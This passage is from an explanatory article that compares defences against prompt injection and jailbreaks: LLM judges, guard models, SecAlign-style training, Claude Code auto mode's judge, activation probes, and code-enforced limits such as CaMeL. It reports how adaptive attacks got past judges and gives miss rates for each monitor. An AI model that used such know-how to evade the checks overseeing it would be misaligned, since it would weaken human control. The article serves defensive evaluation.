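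The attacks may also have been too weak to test the filter fully. Four were fixed attacks aimed at the agent and not designed to mislead a filter. Shi and colleagues then used an automated program to search for attacks that worked against the agent and filter together. The five best succeeded 0.34% of the time. But even against an agent with no filter, those five succeeded only 37% of the time, compared with 70% for attacks the program had developed against unprotected agents. The search seems to have produced weaker attacks, and a skilled person might have found better ones. The experiment shows that a good filter can stop ordinary attacks on its own model, and gives some evidence that it can withstand one kind of automated search.

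### How much HiddenLayer's test shows

HiddenLayer's result and PromptArmor's are compatible. In HiddenLayer's demonstrations, too, the judge caught the attack until McCauley and Schulz adapted it. They did so by hand, with the judge's instructions publicly available, and got past both detectors. A developer who expects determined attackers should give their success more weight than a low error rate on fixed attacks.

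The evidence is limited to two demonstrations, one for each detector. Both used OpenAI's default judge and suggested threshold, so the result applies to what many developers would have installed. But the report gives no success rate, so it's unclear how often such an attack works. It also doesn't show whether gpt-4.1, which did much better in OpenAI's jailbreak benchmark, would have failed too.

The report offers even less support for the idea that sharing a model makes failure worse. It doesn't name the base model, so the two models may not have been the same. OpenAI's examples pair the gpt-4.1-mini judge with gpt-5. McCauley and Schulz also didn't test a judge from another model family, so they can't separate the effect of sharing a model from the weakness of LLM judges in general.

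To test whether a judge is more likely to fail together with a base model from its own family, researchers could protect one base model with several judges, some from the same family and some from others. The judges would have the same instructions and similar accuracy on ordinary attacks. Researchers would spend equal effort adapting attacks to each judge, then count how often it missed an attack that also beat the base model.

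## Which designs make a judge harder to mislead, and what they cost

About three weeks after releasing Guardrails, OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models trained specifically to judge content. If LLM judges fail because they are general-purpose models, this kind of training should help. Other designs change what the judge reads, or limit the damage when the judge is wrong.

### Models trained to judge

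Older safety classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples without the rules behind the labels, so a company that changes its rules has to retrain the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that take a written policy together with the content, reason about how the policy applies, and output a conclusion. A video game forum could give such a model its rules on discussing cheating and rewrite them the next day without retraining it.

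OpenAI built the two models from its general models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, so comparing them with the originals shows what the extra training changed. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). Higher is better in every row.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
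| Judging content correctly under several policies at once | 32.5% | 46.3% | 32.1% | 43.6% |
| Resisting jailbreaks about non-violent crime | 97.9% | 98.2% | 96.0% | 91.6% |
| Obeying the system message when the user's message conflicts with it | 78.0% | 72.8% | 63.9% | 51.2% |
| Withholding a phrase that the developer has forbidden | 90.9% | 78.9% | 66.1% | 43.9% |

The last two rows cover instruction hierarchy, training a model to rank instructions by source, with the system message first, then the developer's, then the user's. OpenAI trained the safeguard models to follow this order, but the smaller one did worse than the model it was based on in all six hierarchy tests, and the larger one did worse in four, for reasons OpenAI could not explain.

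The training therefore made the models better at judging but not consistently better at ignoring instructions they shouldn't follow. OpenAI ran the jailbreak and hierarchy tests with the models acting as chatbots, not in their intended use as classifiers, so they may be more resistant when classifying. But the report doesn't test whether someone can mislead them while they are judging. In Karne's experiment, gpt-oss-safeguard missed most of the harmful requests that Gemma answered.

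The models are also slow and expensive to run. OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its total computing power to this kind of reasoning in some recent launches, and it uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content needs the reasoning. It also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than the reasoning models.

Comparisons between guard models have mostly used single messages. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tested specialist classifiers, moderation services and two general models on 7,232 prompts. Artificial Analysis worked with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models. The benchmark found no single best guardrail, since some models caught more harmful prompts but also blocked more harmless ones. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* found that larger models did not reliably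 have higher recall. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had the highest recall of the 14 models, at 84%, ahead of the much larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general models and seven specialised guardrails on a different task, judging records of agents using tools. They edited successful runs to introduce one of 12 faults, such as a planted instruction or an access key sent to a weather function. When the models had to answer only "safe" or "unsafe", most of the specialised guardrails called nearly everything safe, and most of the general models called nearly everything unsafe. One Llama guardrail flagged 19% of the faulty runs and 2% of the sound ones, while GPT-5 mini flagged 86% and 83%. Averaged over faulty and sound runs, their accuracy was 58% and 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

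In the safe-or-unsafe test by Chen, Huang and colleagues, five of the six specialised guards had a higher average accuracy than every general model except gpt-oss-120b. This doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that general models consistently outperform specialised ones. The best result in the study came from a general model, Qwen3-14B, which reached 84% when given four broad kinds of fault to choose from, but the researchers didn't test any specialised guard that way.

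A developer can reproduce that improvement with little effort by having the judge's instructions list the kinds of fault to look for. Across models, accuracy on these records correlated strongly with skill at reading structured data (about 0.8) and hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks (0.05). Jailbreak benchmark scores are therefore little help in choosing a judge for tool calls.

### Training a model to treat data as data

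Another line of research, which began with StruQ, tries to stop models from following instructions in the data they process. According to *LocalAlign* (2026), StruQ separates trusted commands from untrusted data with reserved markers and trains the model to follow only the commands. A successor, SecAlign, added pairs of answers to the training. For example, if a user asks for a recipe and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the history of yoga, training makes the recipe more likely and the answer about yoga less likely.

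Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that SecAlign training cut the share of AgentDojo's practical tasks that a large Llama model completed from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's developers always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which was often the user's real request. Meta-SecAlign varies the position and uses the model's own answers as training examples. With this training, the same Llama model completed 84.5% of the tasks, and the success rate of a fixed attack fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. The defence adds no computation once training is finished.

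Nobody had adapted those attacks to the defence. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave an automated attacker 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo cases and found that Meta-SecAlign provided almost no protection. The table shows their results for Qwen3.6-27B.

| | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
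| Success of a fixed attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Success of an adaptive attack, 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

SecPO makes two changes. Meta-SecAlign's training penalises the model for drifting away from the original, undefended model's behaviour on contaminated data, which is the behaviour the researchers want to remove. SecPO instead aims for this:

New model's answer to contaminated data = original model's answer to the same data when clean

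The researchers planted the instructions themselves, so they have the data both with and without them. They also train against stronger attacks, choosing the best of 240 attempts for each example. Training a small Llama model this way took 18 hours on 16 NVIDIA H200 chips. They then reused the attacks to train the larger Qwen model in seven hours on eight chips.

The 8.8% is seven successes in 80 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 17%. That is a large improvement on 78.8%, even though the attack method was not the one used in training. But an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts still sometimes succeeds.

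These papers describe defenses for agents rather than judges. A judge should be easier to protect in one respect, because the developer can mark everything it assesses as data, including the user's own message. Meta-SecAlign also improved a skill that judges need. When asked to rephrase commands without carrying them out, the Llama model succeeded 19.8% of the time before the training and 78.9% after it. None of these studies tested whether such training makes a judge's verdicts more reliable.

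*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) also links defensive training to shortcuts that cause false refusals and weaker results on harmless inputs. *Heads of Security* (2026) presents a method that controls how much attention the model gives to untrusted text. It found that SecAlign learned a shortcut from training data, while this method did not learn the shortcut from the same data. The paper also points out that developers who separate instructions from data must still decide which sources to trust.

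### Showing the judge less untrusted text

A judge can't be misled by text it never receives. Anthropic applied this idea to Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks the user's permission before it runs commands or changes files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, often without much attention. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a judge that decides for them.

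One design shows the judge the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It withholds tool results, where planted instructions usually arrive, and everything the agent writes about its own actions, which might include a persuasive excuse. Suppose a file tells the agent to upload the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to do so. The judge doesn't need the file to evaluate the upload, because the user didn't ask for it. The Guardrails judge, by contrast, reads the recent conversation and checks the tool results.

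Anthropic found that restoring the removed text made the judge worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Removing the user's messages as well caught the most dangerous actions, but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. But under the original restriction, if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

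The judge works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions the first flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

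Auto mode did much worse in an outside test, missing 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocking 19.8% of the acceptable ones, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The software allows some actions automatically, without sending them to the judge, but the miss rate was still 70% among those that should have reached it. The test varied how risky an action was and how much it affected, so it probably contained more borderline cases than ordinary use. A judge's error rate depends greatly on which cases the testers choose, as the gap between 17% and 81% shows.

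Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users in August 2026. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual permission requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, but the judge doesn't have to be very good to stop more dangerous commands than people who approve almost everything.

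Apollo Research, a safety company, also attacked the judge with synthetic cases. Anthropic responded by giving the judge more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The added context fits the original design because software can look up whether a repository is public without passing the judge any text that an attacker wrote.

The evidence on prompt injection is harder to interpret. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But attacks on those models without auto mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the judge had almost nothing to stop. The attacks were also optimised against an older Claude model, not the judge.

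To warn the agent, some component still has to read the tool results. Anthropic uses a separate detector that adds a caution to suspicious text before the agent receives it. An attack then has to get past the detector and also produce an action that looks acceptable to a judge that never received the attacker's text.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, it computes a large set of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

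Probability of harm = σ(weights × activations + constant)

The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Since the base model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a mid-sized Google model needs about 377,000 operations for each piece of text, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model.

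One system protects Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe checks every exchange while the model is writing and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate LLM classifier. The system then combines the probe's and classifier's scores with nearly equal weights. The classifier reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own.

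The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23% to computing costs. The new system flagged 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic. Most of that improvement did not come from the new design, because Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The new design's clearest advantage is that it needs only 3.5% of the computing power that the rebuilt version used.

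The newer design may also be more robust. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, paid attackers found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight target questions. In the older design, they had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none, so the difference is encouraging but could be luck.

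Cunningham and colleagues also measured whether their two safeguards miss the same attacks. On past jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. This is unusually direct evidence that adding a different kind of check can help more than adding a second model of the same kind.

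Reading activations doesn't guarantee independence, however. The three internal monitors in Karne's study also missed many of the requests that Gemma answered. Those monitors protected a different model from Anthropic's probe and were trained differently, so the two results are compatible, but a developer can't assume that another probe will work as well as Anthropic's.

The method also needs access to the base model's activations, so a company can add a probe to an open model it runs itself but not to gpt-5, which it can only use through an API. The weapons system covers a narrow subject. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) extends the approach to agents, using activations to look for unsafe tool use as well as harmful text.

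### Limits enforced by ordinary code

Ordinary code can restrict what an agent does without judging any text. Claude Code's auto mode combines such limits with its judge. The software always allows tools that only read or search files, and it allows edits inside the project folder, where the user can review and undo them. Everything else goes to the judge. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user, which limits how long an attacker can keep trying.

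Fixed limits depend on how well people write the rules. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that let some system commands run without asking the user, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. Claude Code's auto mode ignores the broadest ones. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, is safer, but someone has to configure it for each new ability, and a task that needs the internet breaks the isolation.

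*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that tracks where data comes from. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model extracts details from the untrusted text but can't call tools. CaMeL runs the program, records the source of every value, and applies security rules before each tool call. For example, when a user asks the agent to send a document to a colleague, a rule can block the transfer if the address came from an untrusted page.

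CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In return, it offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. But the guarantee extends only as far as its rules, which someone has to write, and the second model can still extract a false detail or write a misleading summary.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six simpler designs based on the same principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. In one, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before reading any outside data. This suits an agent that looks up tomorrow's meetings and emails them to the user, but not one that has to read a message to find out what to do next.

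Checks on an agent's actions can make few wrong interventions but still leave most failures uncorrected. In *GuardianAgentBench*, checks during execution corrected 19.9% of agents' failures and wrongly intervened in 0.5% of cases. Many of those failures were ordinary mistakes, such as choosing the wrong tool, so the 19.9% figure doesn't measure protection against attackers.

### How far independent checks help

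HiddenLayer advised developers to add checks that are independent of the model they protect. That is sound advice, but using a judge from another company isn't enough to make a check independent, because models from different companies often fail on the same inputs.

Limits enforced in code come closest to real independence, because persuasive wording has no effect on a spending cap. Suppose a shop's customer service agent can issue refunds, and the software blocks any refund above $50 or to a card that wasn't used to pay for the order. An attacker who misleads both the agent and its judge still can't get more than $50 for an order. But a payment limit wouldn't stop the agent from falsely telling a customer that the shop gives refunds after two years. The cats-and-dogs assistant has no tools, so its developer can only improve the checks that read its text.
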